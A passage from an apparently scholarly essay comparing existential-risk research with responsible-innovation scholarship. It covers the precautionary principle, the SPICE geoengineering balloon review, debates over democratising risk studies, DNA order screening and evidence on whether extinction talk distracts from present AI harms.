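Stirling argues that treating all four conditions as risk hides political choices. In his account, a company brings a product to the regulator, who assumes it is beneficial and asks only whether the dangers are tolerable. Nobody compares it with other ways of meeting the same need. The regulator then publishes a single answer as "sound science", which hides the assumptions behind it and makes anyone who questions them seem opposed to science. A lack of evidence of harm may mean only that nobody has looked for it, and companies sometimes have good reason to discourage such research.

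This is a problem for existential-risk researchers because Ord's one-in-six estimate for existential catastrophe puts a single number on something that, under this scheme, involves uncertainty and probably ignorance as well. They usually reply that governments have to decide how much to spend on prevention anyway, and that a stated guess is easier to criticise than an unstated one. This is a good defence as long as the number is always presented as a guess.

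The two sides are closer on what to do next. Stirling defends the precautionary principle, which in its classic form holds that scientific uncertainty is no excuse for failing to prevent serious damage. He says a possible hazard still counts when its probability is unknown, particularly if it might be irreversible. Among options that otherwise look similar, he says people should choose the one they can most easily undo, but he denies that the principle means banning things. This reasoning also applies to extinction, which cannot be undone.

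### Nordmann's "if and then"

In *If and Then*, Nordmann (2007), a philosopher of science at Darmstadt, goes further and attacks the habit of arguing from remote possibilities at all. His target was the ethics of nanotechnology, which was then much concerned with immortality, mind-reading machines and redesigned human beings. He noticed that writers often began with a possibility ("if we could do this"), moved to a consequence that demands attention now ("then we must prepare"), and dropped the "if".

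His clearest example is about ageing. If doctors could stop people from ageing, it would be reasonable to ask whether withholding the treatment amounted to killing. That is true, and accepting it commits nobody to anything. But some campaigners for life extension conclude from it that anyone who questions their research today is already complicit in deaths. This would follow only if the research were likely to succeed in time to save those people, which the campaigners have not shown.

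Nordmann objects to such arguments on three grounds. He thinks the arguments rely on credulity, and that they use up ethical concern, which he regards as scarce, on futures that may never come. He also finds them partly unintelligible, because people cannot really imagine being a different kind of creature and so cannot judge whether that would be an improvement. This third objection has little force against arguments about extinction, since people understand well enough what it would mean for everyone to die.

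Nordmann is also suspicious of trend lines. One workshop reported that paralysed patients could send 2 bits a minute to a computer in 2002 and 40 bits a minute about four years later, and calculated that at this rate they might reach the speed of natural speech by 2020. Nordmann replied that no trend led from picking out letters by concentrating to transmitting thoughts. Both sides were partly right. Brain implants have since let some paralysed people speak through a computer at a good fraction of normal speed, but the implants decode the mouth movements patients try to make rather than their thoughts.

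In a 2006 essay, Nick Bostrom argued that assuming human-level AI was impossible, or thousands of years away, was at least as unwarranted as assuming the opposite, and that people should therefore consider the possibility of intelligent machines within 50 years. Nordmann accuses him of treating any possibility that nobody can rule out as if it were as likely as not, and so of reversing the burden of proof. He compares this to creationists demanding equal standing because biologists cannot offer absolute proof of evolution.

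Nordmann's accusation is only partly fair. Bostrom asked his readers to consider a possibility, not to act as though it were certain. Nordmann's example is also weaker now, because companies and governments are planning for the sort of machine intelligence that he called incredible.

Existential-risk researchers also have a general reply: expected-value reasoning keeps the "if", because multiplying a harm by a probability of one in 1,000 does not assume that the harm will happen. This reply works for moderate stakes. But when the stakes are as large as Bostrom's, the "if" remains in the calculation and barely affects the result. In such cases the objection identifies a real problem, which overlaps with the worry about Pascal's mugging. Stilgoe and the risk researcher Andrew Maynard have raised a related concern about predictions of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person.

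Nordmann thinks some concern about the future is justified. He accepts the case of global warming because the public and politicians first satisfied themselves that the trend was real or at least highly plausible, without assuming any breakthrough, and then looked for ways to slow it. For technology, he proposes examining the visions that underlie research already under way. A good deal of existential-risk research meets that standard. There are already funded laboratories that make viruses more transmissible and funded companies that say they intend to build superhuman AI. A critic can question what they are now trying to do without first settling how likely they are to succeed.

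### The SPICE balloon

The British project SPICE (Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering) was a test of whether public scrutiny of this kind could work. EPSRC and other British research councils funded university scientists and engineers to study cooling the Earth by spreading reflective particles high in the atmosphere, as large volcanic eruptions do. The researchers examined which particles to use, how to deliver them and how the climate would respond. The engineers were considering delivering the particles through a hose running from the ground to a balloon some 20 kilometres up.

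The researchers planned a small outdoor test for October 2011 to see how a balloon and hose would behave in the wind. The balloon would rise one kilometre above a disused airfield in Norfolk and spray water. The test could not have affected the climate, and its physical dangers were those of any large tethered balloon.

EPSRC nevertheless made the test subject to a "stage-gate", a review that a project has to pass before it can move to its next phase. In June 2011 the SPICE team put its case to a panel of natural scientists, engineers and social scientists, with Phil Macnaghten in the chair. Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten (2013), in *Developing a framework for responsible innovation*, used the review to try out their four dimensions. The panel had five criteria:

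1. The test is safe, and the team has identified its main risks and reduced them to an acceptable level.
2. The test complies with the relevant regulations.
3. The team has a plan to explain the nature and purpose of the project clearly to everyone concerned.
4. The team has described possible future uses and their effects, and has a way to review them as new information comes in.
5. The team has a way to find out what the public and interested groups think about those uses and effects.

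An ordinary safety review would have covered only the first two criteria. The panel was satisfied on those but wanted more work on the other three. These concerned the technology that the water spray might lead to, so a team could not meet them by showing that the spray was harmless.

Social scientists also held workshops with small groups of the public. Almost all the participants were willing to let the test go ahead, but very few were comfortable with putting particles into the stratosphere. Their answers support the argument that safety and purpose are separate questions, and suggest that people without training in the subject can tell the two apart.

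In September 2011 the research councils postponed the test to give the team time for the extra work. Campaign groups demanded that the government cancel it, since they saw it as a first step towards using the technology. It then emerged that a member of the team and an engineer who had advised at the workshop where the project took shape had applied for a patent on a similar delivery system before the project was proposed. Many of their colleagues learned of the application only when the work was well under way. In May 2012 Matthew Watson, the Bristol scientist who led SPICE, announced that the team had called off the test, citing the patent and the lack of agreed rules for such experiments. The laboratory work and computer modelling continued.

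Without the review, the balloon would probably have gone up in the autumn of 2011 on the basis of a safety assessment, and the team would have had less reason to discuss publicly where its work might lead. But the panel only asked for more work, and the scientists themselves cancelled the flight months later, partly over a patent. None of the five criteria covered who owned the invention, which was a serious gap in a framework concerned with who benefits. The review also covered only the outdoor test and took place after the councils had committed the money, so the panel could not redirect the funds to some other response to climate change.

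The cancellation also meant that the engineers never found out how the hose would behave. Anyone who thinks the world may one day need emergency cooling could regard that as a loss.

The best-known account of the case comes from people who took part in it. Macnaghten chaired the panel, and EPSRC and its social-science counterpart paid for the project in which he, Owen and Stilgoe developed the framework, according to REF's *Governing science and technology responsibly*, a case study for Britain's national assessment of university research. Outsiders might have judged the review more harshly, though the account isn't wrong just because it comes from participants.

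### Responsibility as a form to fill in

SPICE was unusual. Scientists more often encounter responsible innovation as a condition of a grant, and critics within the field say it has become a formality. Smith, Schäfer and Bernstein (2023), in *Governing beyond the project*, drew on interviews with 47 people who worked on responsible innovation in Britain, the European Union and the United States, and on observation inside funding bodies between 2018 and 2021. They found that funders had made responsible innovation the duty of individual research projects and largely exempted their own decisions from it.

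The European Commission's administrators often treated responsible innovation as a new name for the older work on ethical, legal and social implications, and simply relabelled that part of the application form. An American programme on synthetic cells required every application to include "at least one bioethics researcher" but left unclear what that person was supposed to achieve. Owen and colleagues concede that responsible innovation "lacks definition and clarity", which makes it easier for a funder to meet the requirement by doing very little.

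One interviewee worked on an energy project in a poor region. When the team consulted local people, they told the researchers that they most needed water. The grant was for energy, so the researchers could only offer to put them in touch with water charities and talk about how energy might help with their water problems. The team had included the community and listened to it but could not respond to its main need, because the funder had set the project's purpose before anyone applied. An anthropologist on another project observed that everyone in the room was being paid to deliver a technology, however responsibly they did it.

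Timing causes a similar problem inside the laboratory. Scientists usually need preliminary results to win a grant, so they have already made many of the important choices before a social scientist joins them. Career pressure adds to the problem. In one research centre the scientists were sympathetic at first, but most lost interest as other demands took up their time. A junior synthetic biologist said that the team had to word its work carefully to match the research council's definition of responsible innovation.

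Of the 47 interviewees, 33 were social scientists or humanities scholars and only six were natural scientists, so the study mostly records the frustrations of people who wanted more influence. A chemist might instead complain about colleagues who turned up late and slowed the work. But the examples of the energy project and the relabelled form don't depend on how the interviewees felt.

Smith and colleagues want to keep responsible innovation and apply it to funders themselves. They name four points at which funders could change their own practice: agendas, calls for proposals, spaces and evaluations. In the energy case, that could mean asking villagers what they needed before deciding that the call for proposals would be about energy. This is better than adding another question to the application form, but it faces the political obstacles that Stirling describes. British research council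 staff who were told to promote growth and speed up innovation had already struggled to fit responsible innovation into their work. They would have even more trouble with a process that might lead to the conclusion that a favoured technology was unnecessary.

### When time is short and the harms are unequal

Consultation takes time, and delay can kill people in an emergency. A health ministry facing a new epidemic cannot spend a year discussing the purposes of vaccination.

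In *Starting from hopelessness*, Efstathiou, Koshy and Pandit (2025) offer an unusual response from within responsible innovation, questioning whether top-down planning is effective in a crisis. By "hopelessness" they mean wanting an outcome and believing it possible, while accepting the situation as it is and working with what it offers, without a fixed plan. They draw on Taoist writing about strategy, in which a good general watches how events are moving and avoids obstacles that a hero would charge at.

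Their cautionary example is a scheme from the late 1970s in the Indian state of Orissa. Governments, banks, charities and a company set out to relieve poverty among cattle farmers by giving them a breed of cow known for its high milk yield. The cows needed feed, so the planners had a new, high-yielding fodder tree planted on local land and forced some villagers to stop growing wheat and rice. Within two years it was clear the trees could not adapt to local conditions. The organisers had a clear goal and plenty of energy, but they lacked the farmers' knowledge of the land. The contrasting case comes from Wayanad, in southern India, where many different people improvised responses to a crisis as it unfolded.

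So leaving people out does not always save time, because planners have to start again if a quick plan fails. The two Indian cases are ideal types, as Efstathiou and colleagues say, and cannot show how often improvisation beats planning. Their advice also fits some dangers much better than others. They ask people to accept failure as part of creative action, which is sensible for a drought or a flood, where a community can try one thing and then another. But extinction, as Bostrom points out, allows no second attempt. For an engineered pandemic, someone has to plan the safeguards and put them in place beforehand. It is probably best to hold the slow discussions early, so that officials already know what people will accept and whom they trust when an emergency comes.

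Early discussion does not settle how to weigh a small injustice against a large catastrophe. Suppose a government could lower the chance of a laboratory escape by confining work on dangerous viruses to a few expensive laboratories in rich countries. Scientists in the poorer countries where many outbreaks begin would lose the chance to study local diseases, and might have to wait for others to share the results. An existential-risk researcher would probably accept that loss if the reduction in risk was real. Applying the four dimensions would bring the excluded scientists into the discussion and might produce a fairer rule, perhaps with guaranteed access or shared control. If the two sides still disagreed, the framework would provide no further guidance.

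Stirling would think it honest to offer no formula for weighing unfairness against risk, because he thinks any formula would conceal somebody's values. His preference for reversible options helps a little, since a government can lift an unfair rule but cannot recall an escaped virus. But he applies it only when the options are otherwise about equal, and here they are not. Someone still has to judge how much unfairness a given reduction in risk is worth, and the public may get the answer wrong even after debating it openly.

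## The case for a common programme, and doubts about it

Some scholars think each community has a skill the other lacks, since existential-risk researchers know how to rank dangers and responsible-innovation researchers know how to involve the public in decisions. This suggests that the two should work together. Most of those who argue for cooperation come from existential-risk research, and they call for a more varied and democratic field more often than they explicitly call for an alliance with responsible innovation.

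Researchers in existential risk and responsible innovation share several concerns that a common programme could build on. Both groups care about people who will live with today's decisions but have no part in making them. Both want to act early because of the Collingridge dilemma. They also distrust markets left to themselves and expect scientists to answer for more than the accuracy of their results.

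But the two fields agree less than they seem to. Bostrom distrusts markets because they supply too little protection from extinction, a problem governments could in principle fix by paying for more. Stirling distrusts them because they favour technologies that investors can profit from, and a bigger safety budget would not change that. The fields also differ on scientists' duties. An existential-risk researcher might be satisfied if a virologist refused to do a dangerous experiment, while a responsible-innovation scholar would also want her to ask why researchers in her field wanted it done.

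### A critique from inside the field

Cremer and Kemp made the best-known case for changing existential-risk research in *Democratising Risk* (2021). Both were insiders, Cremer at the Oxford institute and Kemp at the Cambridge centre. They criticise what they call the "techno-utopian approach", which combines transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism. Strong longtermism holds that, at least in some situations, people ought to choose whatever has the best expected effect on the long-run future.

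They consider this approach by far the most influential in the field but object that hardly anyone else believes in it. In a survey they cite, 23.6 per cent of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that judges acts by their results. Total utilitarians can only be a fraction of those. In a 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association, 90 per cent of the 760 respondents were men.

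Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that an unpopular view can still be correct, but they worry that the values behind it decide what counts as a catastrophe. If humanity lived fairly and sustainably on Earth for the next billion years without major technological progress, many people would call that a triumph. Under Bostrom's definition, it would be an existential catastrophe, in the same class as a nuclear war that kills everyone, because humanity would never reach technological maturity.

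Ord tries to avoid this by defining existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and leaving a later "Long Reflection" to work out what that potential is. Cremer and Kemp reply that nobody can protect a potential without some idea of what it consists of. Ord's definition includes permanent dystopias, for example, so somebody has to decide now which societies are dystopian. Extinction is an easier case, since it is bad under almost every moral outlook. Cremer and Kemp therefore want researchers to study what could kill people separately from the ethics of which futures are worth having. This would help a common programme, because a sociologist could work on pandemics without taking a position on space settlement.

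Their other main proposal is to democratise the field's judgements. They want more disciplines and backgrounds among the researchers, and they want citizens' assemblies to debate policies and the wider public to approve them before governments act. They give three reasons:

- Everyone bears the risk, so everyone should have a part in choosing which risks to run.
- Varied groups solve problems better. They cite models by Lu Hong and Scott Page in which a diverse group outperforms a more uniform one whose members are individually more accurate.
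- Ordinary people would act as a brake. Cremer and Kemp think it vanishingly unlikely that an assembly would sacrifice a billion living people for a minute improvement in the odds of an intergalactic utopia.

The argument that varied groups solve problems better is the weakest, because everyone in Hong and Page's models is trying to solve the same problem, and people with different values often are not. The argument that the public would act as a brake is more convincing, because there is some evidence that the public is not careless about large dangers. Surveys find little public support for using nuclear weapons, and citizens' assemblies on climate change have recommended sweeping measures.

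Kemp has since applied the idea to climate change. In "Climate Endgame", he and others called for more research on catastrophic warming. A group of critics responded by calling for democratic and inclusive governance. Kemp, Xu and colleagues replied that they strongly agreed and had already proposed using assessments of the worst cases in public deliberation. Scientists would work out how bad climate change could get, and citizens would help decide what to do about it. This is probably the simplest version of a common programme, though it gives the public no part in choosing what the scientists study.

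### Replies to Cremer and Kemp

Cremer (2021) described the paper's reception in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*, which drew many replies. One commenter, who goes by Rubi, thought the paper asserted things it should have argued for. For instance, it says it is unclear why speeding up some technologies and slowing down others would work better than a ban, but it doesn't present the arguments made by supporters of this approach, known as differential technology development. Rubi also complained that the paper praised democracy without mentioning how hard it is to include future generations in one.

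Cremer replied that she and Kemp had set out to list the approach's doubtful assumptions and open questions, and that nobody requires other papers in the field to answer every possible counterargument. She added that little peer-reviewed evidence supports making differential technology development a cornerstone of policy.

Differential development has an advantage over bans, because a ban fails once someone breaks it, while a good vaccine still protects people. But someone has to judge, years ahead, which of two technologies that don't exist yet will be the dangerous one, and Cremer and Kemp are right that nobody has shown how to do this reliably.

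The objection about future generations is harder to answer. Living voters could approve a profitable technology whose dangers fall on people born a century later, who cannot take part in any assembly held today. Leaving the decision to experts wouldn't solve this, because experts also belong to the present generation.

Another reply is that people can reach similar conclusions without being techno-utopians. Someone might hope that a population of 8 billion unmodified humans will live happily on Earth for another 100,000 years, and might count a future life at only 1 per cent of a present one. If people live for about a century, that future contains 8 trillion lives, which together count for as much as 80 billion present lives, ten times the number of people now alive.

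The sum assumes that humanity will probably last that long, which is what Thorstad's opponents have to show. Still, it suggests that the field's odd values matter less to whether extinction deserves attention than Cremer and Kemp imply. Those values matter more to the choice of remedy, because a transhumanist might regard a permanent halt to some line of research as a disaster, while the person in the example has no reason to.

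Cremer also wrote in her post that senior scholars had tried to stop the paper's publication, largely because they feared it would offend funders. She said that she and Kemp did not know whether this fear was justified. Several grantmakers replied that it was not. The philosopher William MacAskill, a leading figure in effective altruism, offered to help fund critical work, and another commenter wrote that whoever had warned Cremer and Kemp did not speak for Open Philanthropy, one of the field's largest donors. These assurances matter, but people who expect punishment keep quiet whether or not it would come. A sociologist who joined a common programme might well depend on donors whose outlook she was there to question.

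### The case for variety

In May 2023 the Oxford and Cambridge institutes held a workshop on pluralism, meaning the acceptance of many methods and values within one field. Eighteen people, including Beard, Thorstad and Anders Sandberg of the Oxford institute, signed the resulting *Statement on Pluralism in Existential Risk Studies* (Futerman et al., 2023). They say that the field has not yet achieved the variety it needs and that it neglects several disciplines, including science and technology studies, from which much of responsible innovation comes.

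Futerman and colleagues' main argument is that the evidence about most existential risks is so sparse that several incompatible starting assumptions may be equally reasonable, so it is prudent to hedge by working from more than one. If ten teams forecast pandemics with the same model and the model is wrong, all ten will be wrong, and their agreement will look like confirmation. A historian of epidemics or an anthropologist who has worked in an outbreak may notice what the model omits. Futerman and colleagues also expect a varied field to find allies more easily, which matters because much of the work of reducing risk is political.

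People with different ethics can work together, as they do at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI). Much of its research rests on utilitarianism. Andrea Owe, an associate, is an ecocentrist who values the flourishing of ecosystems for its own sake and hopes humanity will one day spread them across the cosmos. Both views imply that humanity should first avoid a global catastrophe. In their joint papers, Owe and her utilitarian colleagues deliberately take no position on which view is right.

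This works well, but Owe and her colleagues already held similar views. They agree that distant times and places count equally and that people should do as much good as possible. Someone like Stirling, who doubts that anyone can calculate the correct balance between competing values, would find the same papers harder to endorse.

A third statement, *Essential Principles for Long-Term Survival*, which Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) published in March 2024, uses history to argue for including more people. Eminent academics once helped to mobilise movements around the mistaken belief that famine would kill hundreds of millions. Others warned that humanity was "degenerating". The campaigns that followed greatly harmed people whom the authorities judged unfit to decide for themselves about having children. These examples partly make up for an omission in Price's case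 for taking unlikely catastrophes seriously, which barely covered the damage that false alarms do. The signatories conclude that people who were harmed by past mistakes have special expertise, and that everyone must have a say in how society responds to a threat.

Ord and Kemp both signed, as did Lalitha Sundaram, who works on the governance of science. It is encouraging that Ord and one of his sharpest critics could sign the same document, but they could do so partly because it doesn't specify what having a say involves, or what happens when the public and the experts disagree.

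### Agreeing on what to do without agreeing why

Maas and Stix (2021), in *Bridging the gap*, offer a method for cooperating despite such disagreements. They wrote about AI policy, where some researchers concentrate on present problems such as biased algorithms and others on the long-term dangers of much more capable systems. They suggest that the two camps use Sunstein's incompletely theorised agreements. Lawyers have long relied on such agreements, which also helped make the Universal Declaration of Human Rights possible.

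Such an agreement is suitable when the underlying dispute is intractable and both sides want to address an urgent practical problem. A dispute may be intractable because no one can see how to resolve it or because there is no time to argue it through. Maas and Stix think limits on the use of AI to shape people's beliefs and behaviour would qualify. One camp would support them to protect citizens from manipulation now, and the other to prevent some future regime from permanently entrenching its values.

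They support the proposal with two historical cases. From the 1950s, American scientists and strategists who opposed missile defences kept to a few concrete goals, won over officials, and helped bring about the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. Nanotechnologists, by contrast, quarrelled in public. A 2003 dispute between K. Eric Drexler and the chemist Richard Smalley gave the public a distorted picture of the field, and the researchers missed a chance to press together for responsible development. These cases make the proposal plausible but do not prove much. The American and Soviet governments had their own reasons to limit missile defences, and other movements have surely failed despite being united.

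Maas and Stix describe three ways such agreements can go wrong. If the partners have not established where their agreement ends, it can collapse without warning when the technology changes. A quick deal on one policy can also cut short a discussion that would have led both sides to prefer a better policy. Worst of all, people may agree only on a phrase, such as "AI developers should ensure responsible AI development", which commits nobody to anything, unlike a certificate that depends on named safety tests.

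They also admit that their proposal assumes AI policy is urgent, which some people would dispute. This could be a serious obstacle for existential-risk researchers and responsible-innovation scholars, because the two groups disagree about how much time there is for discussion.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Compulsory screening of DNA orders is a good test of the idea of a common programme. Laboratories can order DNA from companies that build it to a given sequence. Before filling an order, a company that screens compares the sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins and checks who the customer is. If the law requires every company to screen, careful firms don't lose business to careless ones.

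An existential-risk researcher could support the rule to help prevent an engineered pandemic, while a responsible-innovation scholar could support it to make the industry answerable to the public. The scholar might also approve of making the companies that profit from selling DNA pay for precautions that protect everyone else. For anyone who thinks the danger is pressing, the rule meets Maas and Stix's conditions, because it is concrete and the two are unlikely to agree soon on how much future generations count.

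The difficulties start with the design of the filter. Suppose companies receive 100,000 harmless orders a year. A strict filter wrongly delays 1,000 of them, while a looser one delays only 100 but misses more dangerous orders. Suppose also that, compared with the looser filter, the strict one lowers the yearly chance of a pandemic that would kill 10 million people by one in 10,000. It then saves 1,000 more lives a year in expectation, but delays 900 more harmless orders. Most existential-risk researchers would readily choose the strict filter.

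A responsible-innovation scholar might choose it too, but would first ask who had placed the 900 orders. If the check on customers relies on a well-known university address, the delays will mainly affect small companies, community laboratories and scientists in poorer countries, some of whom may be working on local outbreaks. She would also ask where the one-in-10,000 figure came from, since the whole calculation depends on it.

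Existential-risk researchers and responsible-innovation scholars would probably disagree most sharply about secrecy. Existential-risk researchers would see the list of forbidden sequences as an information hazard, because it could tell an attacker what to make and how to disguise it. Responsible-innovation scholars would object that if a security agency keeps the list secret, outsiders can't check it and rejected customers can't contest it. A government could publish the general criteria, keep the sequences confidential, let an independent panel inspect them, and give customers a quick appeal. Both sides could probably accept that arrangement, but only if they negotiate it. If they agree only that companies must screen, the officials who draft the regulations will decide the rules on secrecy and appeals without them.

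### What each side might lose

Existential-risk researchers have reason to fear that a broader programme would dilute their priorities. Bostrom has warned against spending scarce goodwill on "feel-good projects of suboptimal efficacy". Futerman and colleagues expect pluralism to bring more conflict and make the field slower to agree on what matters most, but they think the benefits are worth it. One commenter on Cremer's post worried that the effective altruism movement would split or become too vague to be useful if its funders had too little in common.

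The pluralism statement, which also appeared on the forum, drew blunter criticism. One critic asked exactly which approaches deserved more attention and which should stay neglected. Another suspected that talk of diversity was a way of merging effective altruism into left-wing environmentalism. A defender of the statement rejected this charge, pointing to the range of people who had signed it.

The demand for specifics is fair, because saying that differences are a strength does little to help a funder who can afford ten projects choose among them. But money spent on public involvement can also improve safety. If people refuse a vaccine because they distrust its makers, it protects fewer of them, so a researcher who finds out early what would earn their trust also reduces the risk.

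Cremer and Kemp themselves have the opposite fear, that talk of emergency will strengthen the wrong people. They describe a "Stomp Reflex", in which governments use a crisis to reassert their authority and escape scrutiny. The threat of nuclear war, for instance, led the United States to let one person order a nuclear attack and to build an unprecedented system of official secrecy. They also cite a study of natural disasters which found that more people died where executives used more emergency powers, even after accounting for the disaster's severity.

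Cremer and Kemp also point to Bostrom's essay on the vulnerable world, in which he considers fitting everyone with a "freedom tag" that carries cameras and microphones. Some readers take this as a thought experiment about an extreme case. Cremer and Kemp answer that the essay appeared in a policy journal with a list of policy implications, so an aspiring autocrat could easily quote it.

Responsible-innovation scholars probably share this fear, though this is an inference. They depend on slow, open discussion, and an emergency is the usual excuse for cutting it short. They might also expect large companies to benefit. For example, a DNA supplier with its own screening department could welcome a costly rule that smaller rivals would struggle to afford.

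They might also worry, though this too is an inference, that existential-risk institutes would adopt their vocabulary and drop the democratic part, much as Smith and colleagues found some funders doing. An institute could satisfy the CSER principle that everyone must have a say by holding one workshop after it had chosen its priorities. Cremer and Kemp's proposal would be harder to satisfy this way because it requires the public's approval, which the public might refuse to give.

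## Whether concern about extinction displaces concern about present harms

Responsible-innovation scholars have sometimes raised their objections directly with existential-risk researchers. In the Future of Life Institute's *Balancing the Risks of Future Technologies with Andrew Maynard and Jack Stilgoe* (2017), a podcast made by an existential-risk organisation, both guests said that discussion of artificial intelligence focused too much on remote and speculative dangers. Maynard, who directed a laboratory on risk at Arizona State University, favoured early action to make existential risks less likely, but he objected to spending "millions upon millions of dollars" on a hypothetical superintelligence rather than on biased algorithms and automated decisions that exclude people. Elon Musk gave the institute a sum on that scale, $10 million for research on existential risk from AI, according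 to *AI and the falling sky* (Jecker, Atuire and colleagues, 2024).

Stilgoe agreed. His explanation was that superintelligence is an interesting engineering problem, and that scientists who meet to assess a risk tend to frame it as needing a scientific or technical solution. He found it telling that the answer to superintelligence was usually more AI, supplied by engineers, and seldom less AI or government by politicians. He saw the same habit in the debate about self-driving cars. Engineers and philosophers like to discuss whom a car should hit in an unavoidable crash, because they can treat that as an algorithmic problem. They say less about who will own the cars and what kind of cities will result.

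He also gave a counter-example, the campaign against autonomous weapons, which needs action from those in charge of the armed forces. Maynard then conceded that there was plenty of action on such nearer-term issues.

Stilgoe's point about framing could be right even if no one has neglected present harms, since engineers can describe a real danger in a way that serves their interests. The claim that talk of extinction is a distraction needs separate evidence. Such talk might draw public attention, money or political action away from the harms AI does now, and it could easily affect one of these without affecting the others.

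### Public attention

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim about attention in three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. Study 1 had 3,000 Americans, Study 2 had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 had 4,800 Americans. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a catastrophic risk. Other groups read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the tone the same across groups.

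Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely each was within ten years, and how significant each would be if it happened. If talk of extinction distracts people from immediate harms, those who read the catastrophic headlines should have rated those harms lower.

| What participants rated | Effect of catastrophic headlines in the earlier study | Effect in Study 3 |
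|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 (Study 1)* | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 (Study 1)* | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | +0.36 (Study 2) | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | −0.42 (Study 2) | +0.11 |

\* Statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

Only the result for impact in Study 2 went the way the critics would expect. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, of which three or four would look significant by chance at the usual 5 per cent threshold, so they corrected for this. After the correction the result narrowly missed the threshold (P = 0.051), and the larger Study 3 did not reproduce it. Study 3 had no British participants, so British readers may respond differently. Participants in Study 3 thought AI more likely to cause immediate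 harms than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

Reading a few headlines about extinction probably doesn't make an ordinary person care less about bias or misinformation. This conclusion is narrower than the paper's title suggests. A survey participant can raise both ratings at once, but a minister with time for only one bill this year has to choose its subject. The participants were members of the public recruited through a commercial survey platform, so their answers don't show how a legislator or the head of a research council would react. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, likewise concludes that the experiments are evidence against a simple distraction effect on individuals but don't settle what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulators.

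Newspapers have limited space, so coverage of one risk can displace coverage of another. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) compared press coverage with a database of the risks discussed in academic papers, and found that journalists paid more attention to tangible social harms than academics did. Misinformation, for example, ranked only seventh in the academic papers but was more prominent in the news.

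The 2024 experiments took place before September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a young researcher, resigned from the AI company Anthropic and warned that the industry was gambling with everyone's lives. Extinction then became a leading news story. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, complained that constant attention to such scenarios had made it harder to deal with AI's real harms. By November, Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, was saying that doomsday talk was "stealing all the attention" (Mills, 2026, *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats*). Both men were giving impressions, not counts of articles, but the experiments can't refute them because five headlines are a poor substitute for weeks of television coverage.

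Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, makes a version of Stilgoe's argument about the same episode. He thinks reporters assumed that the people who build AI must know best, and so let the industry set the terms of the debate. This is a fair criticism of the reporting, but it is less convincing as an account of where the idea that AI could cause extinction came from, since Ball lists earlier warnings from Nick Bostrom and Stephen Hawking, neither of whom was selling AI.

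Experts' worries about AI are spread widely. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 specialists to pick the three kinds of AI risk that most concerned them for 2025 to 2030. The most popular choice, weapons and cyberattacks, got only 26.8 per cent. Centralisation of power came next with 23.5 per cent and disinformation third with 22.1 per cent, while dangerous capabilities in AI systems tied for fourth with the loss of a shared sense of reality. These answers give little sign that experts have forgotten present harms, although the question's five-year horizon would have discouraged them from naming more distant risks.

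### Money

Maynard's complaint about money is better supported, at least if one compares totals. The largest funder of work on extreme AI risks is probably Coefficient Giving, a foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy. It said it committed $351 million to AI safety, security and training new researchers in 2025, according to a page on Manifund, a website through which donors fund projects. Its public database lists another $240.6 million for its main AI fund so far in 2026, excluding a single grant of $160 million. Among smaller funders, Longview Philanthropy directed over $60 million in 2025, more than twice its 2024 figure, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*.

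The best comparison on the other side is Humanity AI, a coalition of ten American foundations that pledged $500 million over five years in October 2025 to give people a stake in the future of AI, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*. That averages $100 million a year, less than a third of what Coefficient Giving alone committed in 2025. The coalition's first round of grants, in May 2026, came to only a little over $18 million, according to *Ten Foundations, $500 Million, One Pooled Fund*, a blog post by the company Granted AI whose breakdown does not quite add up to that total.

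These figures are only a rough guide. They omit spending by universities and public research councils, which pay for a good deal of research on bias and privacy, and AI companies' own spending on safety. The categories also overlap, because research on making models follow instructions reliably may prevent small harms as well as large ones.

A gap between two funding totals doesn't show that one field took money from the other. Extinction research would have diverted money from work on algorithmic bias only if its donors would otherwise have funded that work, and there is little sign of this. Humanity AI's members include the Ford, Mellon and MacArthur foundations, which have long supported the arts, labour and democracy. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers' Influence* (2025) describes their aim as reducing developers' control over the technology.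 Coefficient Giving's founders and staff came to AI through effective altruism, and that movement's priorities suggest that their next choice would more likely be pandemics or malaria than facial recognition.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, another donor concerned with extinction, fits this pattern. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, one person's classification of its grants, puts 86 per cent of the roughly $34 million in its 2025 round under AI and 7 per cent under biological risks.

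The present harms that could lose funding include malaria. Jecker and colleagues report that William MacAskill concedes that longtermism supports moving resources away from the global poor and towards preventing existential catastrophe. They also quote the philosopher Amia Srinivasan, who asked why anyone who followed this logic would buy anti-malarial nets "when there's a robot apocalypse to halt". If concern about AI and extinction has taken money from anyone, it has most likely been from people in poor countries whom the same donors would otherwise have helped. The two camps of AI researchers hardly mention these people in their dispute.

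Some critics also argue that talk of all-powerful machines attracts investors. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) accepts that investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold after 2022, to $25.2 billion, but attributes both the investment and the alarm to the success of ChatGPT. That explanation is simpler, though it doesn't rule out that the idea of owning part of something so powerful made some investors more enthusiastic.

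### Laws and summits

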